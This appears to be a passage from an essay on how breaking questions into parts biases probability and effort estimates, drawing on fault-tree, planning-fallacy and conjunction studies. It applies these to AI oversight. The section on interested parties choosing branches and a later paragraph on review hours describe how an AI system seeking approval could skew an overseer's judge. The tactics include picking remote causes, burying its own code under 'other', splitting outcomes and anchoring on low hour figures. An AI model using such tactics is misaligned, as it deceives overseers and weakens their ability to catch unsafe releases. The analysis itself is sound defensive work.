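Suppose an outage has already happened and the overseer asks a judge to divide 100% among the four causes in the payment example. Each cause starts at 1/4, or 25%. If a database fault has a 10% probability based on the evidence alone, and w is 0.3, the judge's estimate for it is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 25% = 14.5%. The overseer then replaces "a database fault" with two branches, "a database disk failure" and "a faulty database query", which together cover the same faults. Two of the five branches are now database faults, so their combined starting value rises to 2/5, or 40%, and the estimate becomes 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%. Although the judge has learned nothing new, the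 estimate for database faults has risen by 4.5 percentage points and the estimate for each of the other three causes has fallen by 1.5.

Ding and Feldman's replication involved 603 Americans, more than all the original samples together. They found partition dependence again for the questions about the weather, a women's lacrosse league and K.T.'s job, though the effects were weaker. They found no consistent effect for a question about which of 30 stocks would rise most, or for a choice between a certain $10 and a bet of $50 on one of those stocks. In the original, 23% took the bet with yes-or-no wording and 11% with many-way wording, a difference that was only just significant in a one-sided test. The replication did not repeat this part exactly, because nobody could win the money. Ding and Feldman call their replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under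 Uncertainty*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the result as mixed. Partition dependence in estimates looks real but smaller than it first seemed, and the evidence that it changes decisions is weak.

Letting judges express uncertainty doesn't solve the problem either. In the two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, untrained judges gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single figure, and their answers still depended on the partition.

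### The car that wouldn't start

Support theory and partition dependence both offer possible explanations for an experiment older than either. A fault tree is a diagram in which engineers sort the ways a system can fail into branches. In *Fault trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when branches are missing. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the details. College students saw a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. They estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each branch, and the numbers had to add up to 100. The full diagram had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two shorter versions each left out three of the named branches, so students who saw one of these should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems".

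| Branch | Full diagram (93 students) | Without starting system, ignition and mischief (29 students) | Without battery, fuel and engine (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
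| "All other problems" if consistent with the full diagram | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

In the first short diagram, "all other problems" also had to cover the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Its share should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8% to match the full diagram, but it reached only 14.0%. Most of the removed branches' share went to the branches that remained. The comparison shows that the groups' estimates were inconsistent, but not which group was closer to the real causes of car trouble.

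Under support theory, "all other problems" is a packed description, and students who don't see ignition faults in the diagram may forget them or give them too little weight. Under partition dependence, the number of lines sets the starting value. The causes that the short diagram merged into "all other problems" took up four of the seven lines in the full diagram, so they started at 57%. In the short diagram they had one line of four, which lowered their starting value to 25%.

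Counting lines cannot explain the whole result. A judge who starts at 25% and adjusts towards 46.8% should end up between the two, but the students ended up at 14.0%. With the other short diagram they ended up at 22.7%, also below 25%, although the full diagram implied 61.1%. The 46.8% may be too high because it comes from four separate lines, but the formula above limits the excess. Every line in the full diagram receives at least w/7, and students gave mischief only 5.1%, so w was at most about 0.36. Even at that maximum, the evidence alone would have put the merged causes at about 41%. Something other than a pull towards equal shares must have made students neglect those causes, and forgetting or inattention would have that effect.

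A follow-up study supports the same conclusion. People who saw a short diagram also judged starting failure from all causes to be less likely than people who saw the full one did. That question has two possible answers whichever diagram people saw, so the number of branches should not matter unless people count every branch as a separate possibility. Support theory predicts the difference directly.

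Other results are easier to explain by counting. *Fault trees* reports that adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches had only small effects, whereas presenting one branch as two made it seem more important. If only reminders mattered, extra detail within a branch should have had a larger effect. Still, support theory also allows for a rise when people judge two pieces separately, so the split-branch result fits both accounts. The Sunday question is a better test because neither wording reminds anyone of a forgotten day, and support theory doesn't explain why so many people answer exactly 1/7. The two effects probably occur together, with counting mattering most when judges know little and neglect of unnamed causes mattering most when they know of causes they could forget.

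A hint in the instructions may also have contributed to the fault-tree result. The instructions described the diagram as showing "major deficiencies" that keep a car from starting. A student who saw only three could reasonably infer that anything missing was minor, even though the instructions also described the list as probably incomplete. Professional mechanics, with an average of about 15 years' experience, should have needed such hints less. When 16 of them saw the diagram without the starting system, ignition and mischief, they gave 21.5% to "all other problems". The answers of 13 mechanics who saw the full diagram implied that the figure should have been 44.1%. The mechanics gave about half the consistent figure, while students with the same shortened diagram gave less than a third of theirs. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students to what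 was missing. The groups are too small to show whether the difference between mechanics and students is real, but expertise did not eliminate the error.

### When an interested party chooses the branches

In oversight, the list of branches may come from an AI system whose reward depends on the verdict. Suppose the system that wrote the payment software is rewarded if the company releases it, and a reviewing system is rewarded if the release is blocked. If support theory is right, the reviewer should name as many causes of an outage as it can. The writer would never gain by naming a failure, so it should leave "an outage" packed and name the ways the release could go well.

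On the narrow-interpretation account, the writer could lower the judge's estimate by naming unlikely causes. For example, the writer might ask about "an outage from a solar storm, a leap second or any other cause", which looks like a thorough and candid list. If the judge then thinks about solar storms instead of memory leaks, the estimate goes down. The reviewer would look for different kinds of causes that the evidence supports but the judge would not have thought of. A reviewer that only wanted to inform the judge might well produce the same list, so its content alone would not reveal the motive.

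Leaving a branch out may lower its estimated probability even more. Asked which component caused an outage, the writer could name the database, the network and the partner bank, and leave its own code under "any other cause". The fault-tree results suggest that readers would then shift much of the blame from the code to the named components.

With partition dependence, only the number of lines on each side matters, not their content. Suppose the judge directly estimates a 10% chance of an outage. Five of those points come from the evidence, and the other five come from giving a weight of one tenth to a starting value of 50%, an equal share for each of the two outcomes. If the reviewer lists four causes of an outage beside a single line for "no outage", the starting value becomes 80% and the estimate rises to 13%. If the writer keeps the outage on one line and divides "no outage" into three,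 the starting value becomes 25% and the estimate falls to 7.5%. However many lines the reviewer adds, the starting value stays below 100%, so the estimate stays below 15%, the level above which the company blocks a release.

That ceiling disappears if the judge answers a separate yes-or-no question about each cause. Each question then has its own starting value of 50%, which adds 5 points to the total. With four causes, the recomposed estimate is 5 + 4 × 5 = 25%, and with eight it is 45%, even though the evidence still contributes only 5 points.

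An overseer could test which of these tactics works on a given judge by varying one thing at a time. Replacing plausible causes with remote ones, without changing the number of lines, should lower the estimate if the narrow-interpretation account is right but have no effect if only counting matters. Spreading the same causes over more answer lines tests whether the number of lines matters, though support theory can also predict a higher estimate when the judge gives a separate probability for each line.

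## Does listing the steps of a task inflate expected effort?

An overseer has to estimate work as well as probabilities. For example, before a company releases new payment software, it must decide how many hours of a reviewer's time to set aside. Suppose the reviewer first estimates four hours. The overseer then asks about each step, and the reviewer allows 1.5 hours for reading the code, 1 for running test payments, 1.5 for checking the database under load, 1 for checking the partner bank's message format and 1 for writing a report. The steps are done one after another, so they add up to six hours, which contradicts the reviewer's first estimate.

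Research on this subject began because people commonly underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks took longer. Daniel Kahneman and Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) attributes it partly to how people plan. They imagine the task going well from beginning to end, and they picture the main steps but few of the minor ones and hardly any interruptions. Unpacking the task into steps is supposed to correct the estimate by bringing the forgotten steps to mind. Support theory says that listing the causes of an event affects its judged probability in a similar way.

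As with probabilities, only the actual outcome can show whether six hours is a better estimate than four. If the review takes six and a half hours, the list made the estimate more accurate. If it takes four, the list caused a 50% overestimate. If it takes twelve, the list helped a little, but the company will still run out of time.

It also matters whether the reviewer is estimating the time spent working on a task or the time at which it will be finished, a distinction made by Wiese and colleagues. Six hours of review may take three days if the reviewer has meetings and other work. People underestimate completion times more than working times, because delays from outside the task affect only completion times. The company is setting aside working hours, for which the planning fallacy is weaker, so the list may have less error to correct.

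### The first experiments on unpacked time

*If you don't want to be late, enumerate* (Kruger and Evans, 2004) tested unpacking on everyday tasks such as Christmas shopping, getting ready for a date, formatting a document and preparing food. People who first listed everyone they planned to buy a gift for predicted they would need more days for their shopping than people who didn't make a list. In the formatting task, participants estimated how long it would take to make a plain text match a formatted one. Those who first listed the separate jobs, such as adding italics, punctuation and special characters, gave longer estimates.

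Kruger and Evans also measured how long people took to finish. Xiao (2025), in *Essays on the Consumer Journey of Goal Planning and Goal Pursuit*, reports that unpacking did not affect these times, so the longer predictions were more accurate. Unpacking raised estimates when the document needed four kinds of formatting change, but lowered them slightly, and not significantly, when it needed only two. This fits the idea that listing steps raises estimates by reminding people of steps they would otherwise forget, since there is little to forget in a task with two parts.

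In Kruger and Evans's experiments, people's predictions were too short to begin with, so anything that lengthened them moderately would have looked like an improvement. Peetz, Buehler and colleagues make this point in *Bigger Not Better* and add that unpacking usually did not help predict which people would take longer than others. For an overseer, predicting which reviews will take longer may matter more than getting the average right. If step lists add 50% to every estimate of review time, the average may be right while difficult reviews still get too few hours and easy ones too many.

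### When the first estimate is already about right

Peetz and colleagues tested what happens when there is no large error to correct. They used the same method to study spending instead of time. Some students listed their expected purchases with prices and then predicted their total spending, while others predicted the total without a list. Later, all the students reported what they had spent. Students tend to underestimate their spending over an ordinary week, but not by much for a particular weekend, holiday or evening out.

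| What people predicted | Prediction as a share of actual spending, no list | With a list |
|---|---|---|
| A week (first study) | 64% | 98% |
| A weekend | 81% | 149% |
| A holiday | 85% | 121% |
| A week (final study) | 75% | 99% |
| One event | 94% | 131% |

The lists raised predictions in every case, by about 50% to 117%. This almost eliminated the error for weekly spending, but in the other three cases it replaced a small underestimate with a larger overestimate. The lists therefore seem to have raised predictions whether or not the first prediction needed raising. They also weren't very accurate, since people in the first study bought only about half the things they had written down.

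The samples were small and many people dropped out; only 83 of the 185 in the holiday study completed the follow-up. Still, the final study compared weeks with single events in one group of students and found the same pattern. The increase was also much larger than among Hill's search planners, perhaps because Peetz's students had no earlier figure to defend and could simply add up the listed prices.

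### Estimates for whole projects and for their steps

In 2008, Darryl Forsyth and Christopher Burt ran three experiments comparing the time people allocated to a single task with the total they allocated to its subtasks. The total was larger each time, which they called the segmentation effect. Rounding could explain this, because someone who allows five minutes for each of several two-minute jobs will allow far too much time overall. But in the third experiment, participants marked a time line instead of giving a number, and Forsyth and Burt concluded that rounding probably wasn't the cause. The difference between the two allocations doesn't alone show which is closer to the time needed.

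Software companies often have to choose between estimating a project as a whole and adding up estimates of its parts, and they usually learn afterwards how many hours the project took. In *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen had seven teams at a Norwegian consultancy estimate two of its real projects from their specifications. Each team consisted of a project manager and one or two developers who knew nothing about either project. Each team estimated one project as a whole and the other by adding up estimates for the activities in the company's standard breakdown.

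| Project and actual hours | Estimates of the whole | Average error | Sums of the activities | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1,340 hours | 540; 1,500; 2,200 | 45% | 1,054; 1,152; 1,496; 1,920 | 23% |
| B: 766 hours | 860; 960; 1,344; 1,600 | 55% | 760; 1,070; 1,168 | 31% |

The sums were more accurate but not higher. For project A, teams averaged 1,413 hours when they estimated the whole and 1,406 when they added up activities. For project B, the averages were 1,191 and 999. The sums were more accurate for project A because they varied less, and no team that added up activities was as far off as the teams that guessed 540 and 2,200. This would be expected if errors on separate activities partly cancel, which is a different benefit from the one Kruger and Evans were looking for.

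Seven teams are too few for the comparison to show much. The teams also had about 90 minutes to estimate the activities but only 60 to estimate the project as a whole, so the extra time may explain some of the improvement. Breaking the project into activities also didn't make the teams better at judging their own uncertainty. They gave a minimum and maximum for each project and were on average 86% confident that the actual hours would fall between them, but with either method the actual hours did so in only three of seven cases.

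Jørgensen found only two earlier comparisons of this kind. In one, by Kjetil Moløkken, software professionals who added up estimates for separate activities were more over-optimistic than those who estimated the work as a whole. In the other, published in 1997, Terry Connolly and Doug Dean found that breaking down programming work improved accuracy in one experiment but not in another. Wiese and colleagues list Connolly and Dean's work among the studies in which unpacking failed, along with a study by Stephanie Byram from the same year. In Byram's study, telling participants to consider possible problems or surprises also did not change their predictions. Huang (2021) found in two surveys of online workers that unpacking a to-do list did not reduce the planning fallacy.

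These results may be mixed partly because a list of steps is also a plan for success. It includes what the reviewer will do but may leave out the test server that crashes or the colleague who doesn't reply. Wiese and colleagues cite research in which a detailed plan made people's predictions even more optimistic. To try to counter this, they had people plan backwards from the finished task to the present. In all four of their experiments, people who planned this way predicted later completion than people who planned forwards. In the fourth, which recorded when people finished, their predictions were also less biased.

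### Which steps are on the list

Kruger and Evans had people write their own lists, but in oversight someone else may write the reviewer's list and choose which steps to mention. In *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas tested how much the choice of steps matters, using examples that people would not normally think of as separate steps. In one experiment, three groups of Italian students (152 in total) looked at the same dictionary entry and estimated how long it would take to format. The average estimate was 8.5 minutes when the question named no steps, 6.2 minutes when it mentioned italics and boldface, and 12.7 minutes when it mentioned special phonetic characters.

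The students differed in computer skills, and adjusting for this changes the three averages to 9.7, 6.3 and 11.5 minutes. The fall from naming quick steps was statistically significant, but the rise from naming slow ones was not, so the evidence that a list can shorten an estimate is stronger here than the evidence that it can lengthen one. The researchers' explanation is that people focus on the named steps and judge the rest of the task by them, as they do with untypical examples in probability judgments.

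The position of a step had an effect too. Another 101 students imagined getting ready for a date after a run. Averaged across men and women, their estimates were 58 minutes when the question named no steps, 74 when it mentioned taking off their running clothes, and 49 when it mentioned putting on the clothes they had chosen. Only the difference between the early and late steps was clearly significant. The students estimated that undressing took about four minutes, far too little to account for the gap. Those who read about the last step listed at least as many activities as those who read about no step, so they hadn't forgotten the earlier ones, but they allowed about 9 minutes for each instead of 13.

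Hadjichristidis and colleagues think that people mentally rehearse a task in order and picture what comes after the named step in more detail than what comes before it. A further experiment with 67 people supports this, as those who read about the early step reported picturing the preparations more fully. This explanation is compatible with the finding that backward planning, which also begins at the end, produces longer predictions. Backward planners write down every step, whereas the students who read about one late step had to fill in the rest themselves.

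When the question named steps that people think of anyway (taking a shower and getting dressed), the estimates did not differ significantly from those given without a list. A moderate increase is still possible, because the experiment had only 125 students in three groups, and both groups that read about a step gave higher average estimates (58 and 65 minutes) than the group that didn't (49 minutes). None of these experiments measured how long the tasks took, so they can't show which wording gives more accurate estimates.

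*Completion Time Estimates Under Epistemic versus Aleatory Uncertainty*, a poster by Carney and Ülkümen, reports two studies that distinguish uncertainty people attribute to chance from uncertainty they attribute to a lack of knowledge or skill. In the larger study, 1,150 online participants first read an article that presented cooking as either a game of chance or a game of skill. They then saw a recipe split into either 5 or 15 steps, with the same information in both versions. The longer list raised estimates of cooking time only among people who had read that cooking was a matter of chance. Carney and Ülkümen suggest that these people see each extra step as another opportunity for something to go wrong, while people who think of cooking as a skill may find detailed instructions helpful. The difference between the two groups was only just significant (p = 0.04), so the result needs replicating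 before anyone relies on it.

The effect may also depend on when the work will happen. In five studies reported in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, Moher found that unpacking lengthened estimates less for tasks in the distant future, apparently because people think about the steps of such tasks more abstractly. The effect may also differ for activities whose length people can choose. *How do consumers estimate a good time?* (2011) summarises research by Claire Tsai and Min Zhao, who found that estimating the parts of an event separately increased the total time people expected to spend on it if the event sounded pleasant, but reduced it if the event sounded unpleasant. The length of a code review is partly a choice, because a reviewer can always stop early.

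### Sorting the work into categories

Overseers can also divide work into categories instead of steps, for example by splitting 30 changed files into ten interface files, ten tests and ten settings files. Xiao, in research with Joy Lu, found that this kind of split lowers time estimates. About 400 people estimated how long someone would need to format 9, 15 or 30 dictionary entries for names of bones. Half saw only the total, and half saw it divided equally among bones of the arms and hands, the legs and feet, and the torso. For 30 entries, the average estimate was about 62 minutes among people who saw only the total and 43 minutes among those who saw the categories (calculated on a logarithmic scale and converted back to minutes). The difference was smaller for 15 entries, and for 9 it fell just short of statistical significance.

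Xiao's explanation is that a small group of similar jobs looks easy, and people don't fully account for there being three such groups. A list of steps, by contrast, makes a single job look more complicated. Nobody in this experiment did the formatting, so we can't tell whether the lower estimates were less accurate.

A second experiment did record how much people went on to do. About 200 participants said how many pictures they would count coloured dots in, for 10 cents each and up to 30 pictures. Those who planned to do at least one picture planned 18 on average when they gave one number, and 24 when they gave separate numbers for red, blue and green dots. Both groups then completed between 9 and 10 on average, including the people who had planned none. So listing the colours separately increased how much people planned to do, but not how much they did. However, the plans weren't binding,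 and people could have stopped for reasons other than misjudging the work.

In another of Xiao's experiments, some participants saw a reminder that each picture takes about 70 seconds, along with the total time for the number they had entered. The reminder reduced the average plan from 67 pictures to 54 among people who planned by colour, but made no significant difference among people who gave a single number. With the reminder, the colour group still planned more pictures than the single-number group.

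### Estimates from language models

If the reviewer is a language model, the planning fallacy may not be the right starting point. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, prompted four models to estimate how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing or debugging code, and then timed them. The median estimate was about six times the actual duration for GPT-5 and nearly four times for GPT-4o, both of which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models. Two small open models underestimated, at 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual duration. In six longer tasks that required tools, the initial estimates were off by a factor of five to ten. Garikaparthi argues that models learn from training data how long people take but have no access to their own speed, which depends on hardware and other things outside the prompt.

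Models also estimate how long people will need, which is closer to what the company wants to know. *BRIDGE* (2026) describes prompting Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate how many minutes a human expert would take. Each prompt included a task description and reference examples covering the expected range of difficulty.

Neither work compares estimates made with and without a list of steps. A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no test that does, though one may exist. If lists raise models' estimates as they often raise people's, a list would make GPT-5's predictions of how long it will take worse and might improve those of the two open models. But the effect in people depends heavily on the list, so even the direction of the effect in models needs to be tested.

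### How many hours to set aside

Choosing either four or six hours carries risks for the company. With 40 hours of reviewing time a week, it could check ten changes at four hours each, but only six at six hours each. If four hours would have been enough, allowing six means that four changes wait or go through unchecked. If six hours are needed and the company allows four, the reviewer may sign off on the last steps without doing them properly.

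Records of earlier reviews are the best basis for choosing an estimate. Wiese and colleagues cite experiments in which people who based their predictions on past completion times were no longer biased. In Jørgensen's recordings of the teams' discussions, accurate estimates of a whole project seemed to depend on somebody remembering a very similar one. He therefore recommends adding up the activities unless such a project is available. If the company has logged comparable reviews that took about five hours, it should start from five hours, whatever the list adds up to. Without comparable reviews, the six-hour total is easier to defend, mainly because sums were less erratic than guesses in Jørgensen's experiment, not because they were higher. The company can then compare later totals with the hours reviewers use. If the totals are 20% too high on average, it can divide the six-hour total by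 1.2 and set aside five hours.

The wording of the request also affects estimates. *Time Prediction Biases* describes an experiment in which IT professionals predicted how much of a project they could finish in a fixed time. Those given 20 hours expected to finish about 20% of it, while those given 100 hours expected to finish 50%, which implies half the pace. An overseer should therefore ask how long the review will take, not how much of it fits into two hours. Reviewers who estimate several steps in a row also tend to stay close to their previous answer. Software professionals' median estimate for a medium-sized task was 195 hours after they had estimated a large task and 95 hours after they had estimated a small one.

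An AI system that benefits from quick approval could use these effects to shorten the review of its work. It could mention only the quick checks, sort the files into small groups or suggest a low number of hours. Suggesting a low number may be the most effective. In another experiment from *Time Prediction Biases*, software professionals gave a median estimate of 160 hours when they knew nothing of the customer's expectations. When they had heard that the customer expected the job to take four hours, their median estimate was 60, even though they had been told to ignore this. The reviewer should therefore estimate the hours before seeing any figure or breakdown from the system.

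## Why the direction of error depends on how the branches combine

The hours for the steps of a review add up, and so do the probabilities of mutually exclusive causes of an outage. But the steps of a safety argument must usually all hold. A conjunction states that several things are all true, while a disjunction states that at least one of them is. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes safety cases as structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, in which each claim follows from the conjunction of the claims below it. Some test items in *Latent Coherence* also have this form, with claims that split into two to five subclaims.

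Support theory's inequalities apply to disjunctions, such as "an outage from a database fault or a memory leak", but not to conjunctions, such as "the charges are correct and the database can carry the load". The second premise, that oversight lists parts in the way that produces the effect, therefore needs checking for each kind of argument.

### How one habit produces opposite errors

Suppose a release is safe if five independent conditions hold, each with a probability of 97%. The probability that all five hold is 0.97⁵, or 86%. The overseer asks about each condition, "Could this fail?", and the question leads the judge to raise the estimated probability of failure from 3% to 10%. The judge's estimate that all five hold falls to 0.90⁵, or 59%, and the release looks much riskier than it is.

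Now suppose that each condition has only a 90% probability of holding, and the overseer asks, "Does this hold?" If the judge estimates 97%, the product rises from 59% to 86%, and the release looks much safer than it is. In both cases the judge overestimates the probability of what the question asks about by seven points.

A plain yes-or-no question probably doesn't have this effect, since people's estimates for the two sides usually sum to about 100%. The effect is more likely if the question also names ways the condition could fail, such as a rounding error or a duplicate charge. The direction of the error may also differ between models. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), separate probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels summed to 1.14 on average for one model and 0.71 for another.

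A pull towards equal shares, by contrast, lowers the product however the overseer words the question. If each yes-or-no answer is weighted one tenth towards a starting value of 50%, an estimate of 97% becomes 92.3%. The product then falls from 86% to 67% for five conditions, and from 74% to 45% for ten. The same pull raised the total for separate causes of an outage, so it makes the work look riskier in both cases.

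An overseer can also turn a chain into a list of failures, because "all five conditions hold" is the opposite of "at least one fails". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* considers two ways to combine confidence. The product method multiplies the probabilities that the claims hold. The sum of doubts method adds up the probabilities that they fail and subtracts the total from 100%, so five doubts of 3% each leave 85% confidence, and five of 10% leave 50%. The second premise is therefore true of chains when the overseer asks about failures and names ways they could happen. The inflated risks then reduce confidence in the overall claim, though the same tendency would increase it if the overseer asked for reasons why each step holds.

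Longer chains are more sensitive to such errors. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for building safety cases, suggests that the product of 15 to 25 claims held with "high" confidence may deserve only "medium" confidence. For 25 claims, the product is 78% if "high" means 99%, but 47% if it means 97%. Such an argument lacks stability, because small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims can greatly change the probability of its conclusion.

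### Why people overrate chains

One reason to multiply anyway is that people judge conjunctions badly when they consider them as a whole. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave 142 students a description of Linda, the socially conscious woman from the journalist-or-realtor experiment. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second option cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Judging a conjunction to be more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

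The students may have taken "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she was not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore asked 119 others to rate the probability of each statement on a nine-point scale, which gives less reason to read the statements as opposites. Still, 82% rated the conjunction higher. Practising physicians made the same error with symptoms in 91% of cases on average, although the instructions said that a patient could have several symptoms. Training in statistics helped when the two statements appeared side by side, and only 36% of 64 graduate students then committed the fallacy. It made no difference when the statements were in a longer list, which is closer to how subclaims appear in a real argument.

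Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge probability by how well a description fits their picture of the case. Adding that Linda is a feminist makes the description fit her better but also makes it less probable. Likewise, a detailed account of why a software release will go well could seem more probable than the bare claim that it will.

People also overestimate the probability of long conjunctions. An experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a bet on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red, which wins 50% of the time. Most people preferred to bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with each marble put back, which wins 48% of the time. But they preferred the 50% bet to one on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which wins 52% of the time. A judge with the same tendencies would overestimate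 the chance that every part of a release works and underestimate the chance that at least one part breaks.

*Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) tested whether people overestimate the chance of two events both happening because they misjudge each event or because they combine the estimates badly. Forty-one students in Basel watched samples of marbles from four boxes, estimated the share of coloured marbles in each, and then estimated the chance of particular results from two boxes at once. Students who relied on memory were within 3 percentage points of the truth on average for single boxes, but overestimated the combined chances by 19 to 22 points. Students who could see their earlier estimates overestimated the combined chances by only 6 to 10 points.

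Most of the students who relied on memory seemed to average the probabilities, giving more weight to the lower one, instead of multiplying them. If the lower one has a weight of 0.8, 50% and 80% combine to 56%, while the correct answer is 40%. An average is higher than the lowest value in it, so this habit would produce the conjunction fallacy. It would also let an AI system make a doubtful argument look better by adding a nearly certain step.

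Averaging can also explain errors about disjunctions, like the one in the journalist-or-realtor experiment. *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* (Carlson and Yates) found such errors to be very common. However, *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981) concluded that people use different strategies, so averaging is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) found that people quickly learned to combine probabilities in a format that let them add, but had great difficulty learning to multiply. This is a reason to leave the multiplication to a machine, provided the estimates are suitable for multiplying.

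### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, argued that people often underestimate an outcome's probability when they list many stages it must pass through and multiply the probabilities of each. He called this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example was Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which listed six stages on Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the following March Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

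This doesn't prove that 2% was a bad forecast, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The wiki article *multiple stage fallacy* accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable in advance. It says the error was probably in the 50% given to each late stage, which should have been the chance that a candidate who had already passed the earlier stages would pass that one too.

A product can be too low for three reasons. The simplest is that the judge wrongly treats the conditions as independent. Suppose the payment software comes from either a careful team, whose work meets each of five conditions with a probability of 99%, or a careless team, whose work meets each with a probability of 60%. If the judge considers the two teams equally likely, each condition has a probability of 79.5%, and multiplying the five probabilities together gives 32%. But a careful team will probably meet all five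 conditions, and a careless team will probably miss at least one. The correct figure is the average of 0.99⁵ and 0.60⁵, which is 51%.

Another judge knows that the probabilities should be conditional but raises them too little after each success. Software that has met four conditions probably comes from the careful team, so the chance that it meets the fifth is 94%. If the judge moves only halfway from 79.5% to the correct figure at each step, the product is 41%. Yudkowsky thinks this error is hard to avoid, because imagining a surprising success changes people's beliefs less than seeing one.

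The product can also be too low because the argument leaves out other ways the conclusion could be true. The partner bank's software might reject the new message format without causing an outage, because the system switches back to the old format. If there is a 59% chance that all the listed conditions hold, and half of the remaining cases also avoid an outage, the chance of avoiding an outage is 59% + 0.5 × 41%, or about 80%. When an argument's steps together guarantee its conclusion, the probability that they all hold is only a minimum for the conclusion's probability.

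Dependence can also make a combined probability too high. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) distinguishes complementary arguments, whose parts work together much like a conjunction, from alternative arguments, which each support the claim separately. Suppose that two research papers each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and either would be enough to show that a system is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 4%, but if both papers rest on the same doubtful assumption, it could be 20%.

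Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was of Jeff Kaufman's estimate that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would probably fail. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained, and that he knew of no alternative route likely enough to matter. He agreed that it is hard to fully imagine the earlier steps succeeding, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how large this problem might be. Kaufman's figures implied about a 3% chance that someone would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that happened, cryonics would probably have become a large and successful field, making nearly all the later failures less likely.

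Yudkowsky also claimed that people prefer middling probabilities, so that anyone can push a product towards zero by listing more stages, and that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to do so. This preference resembles the pull towards equal shares. Kaufman denied being a motivated sceptic, but his first model had so many categories for "other" failures that they alone implied a 75% chance of failing. He later reduced them.

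These replies support careful multiplication. The three errors show that the product is only as good as the conditional estimates and the list of routes, but they don't show that an overseer should avoid multiplying. Yudkowsky's advice never to use the method goes further than his two examples justify.

### Does multiplying judged parts help?

Kaufman pointed out that businesses often multiply the shares of customers who pass each step towards a purchase, and that this works much better than guessing the final share. But a business can check each of those shares against its records. There is little evidence on the harder case, a chain of judgments about a single event.

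*The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked for tests of whether multiplying probabilities improves yes-or-no forecasts. It relied mainly on a 2006 survey by Michael Lawrence and colleagues, which found few comparisons of decomposed and direct forecasts. In one study cited in the survey, Edmundson found that people forecast a series of figures better when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random part separately. The review acknowledges that this is quite different from multiplying the probabilities of several steps. A commenter objected that live betting odds in sport strongly support decomposition.

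Research on multiplying quantities goes back further. *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975) found that splitting a problem improved judgments, especially when people knew little about the answer. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong tested this with 280 people and ten quantities. Some estimated a quantity directly, while others estimated components that the researchers then multiplied.

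Direct estimates of the annual number of car accidents in the United States were wrong by a factor of about 93 on average, and recomposed ones by a factor of 1.9. Decomposition improved estimates for five of the six large quantities, though the gain was statistically clear for only three, and it worsened estimates for three of the four small quantities. Direct estimates of the annual number of Argentine immigrants were wrong by a factor of 4.9, and recomposed ones by a factor of 47, apparently because the components were no easier to judge than the total. MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that decomposition helps only when the answer is both extreme and uncertain and the components are easier to estimate. They also warned that errors in the same direction compound. If two components are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

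A direct estimate of the probability that a software release is safe can rarely be wrong by a factor of 93, because no probability exceeds 100%. The conditions that favoured multiplication are more likely to arise with rare disasters. MacGregor and Armstrong mention very small probabilities as another kind of extreme value, but they didn't test any.

*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) found that probabilities recomposed with the law of total probability were more reliable and more accurate than direct estimates. The paper attributes the gain to smaller random errors and less extreme judgments. This result supports averaging over cases but provides little evidence about multiplying a long chain, where a shared bias compounds. The study by Nilsson and colleagues gives more support to multiplication, because the students judged the parts well but combined them badly.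 However, the boxes were independent and the students had seen many samples from each, while a judge of an AI system's argument usually has neither advantage.

### The product rule and the weakest-link rule

An overseer can avoid multiplying probabilities by accepting a claim only if every step passes a threshold. This is the weakest-link rule, since only the lowest estimate matters. Ought's experiment on factored evaluation used a version of it. The rule does not adjust for the number of steps. With a threshold of 90%, it accepts an argument with fifty steps at 97% each, although the probability that all fifty are correct is only 22% if the steps are independent.

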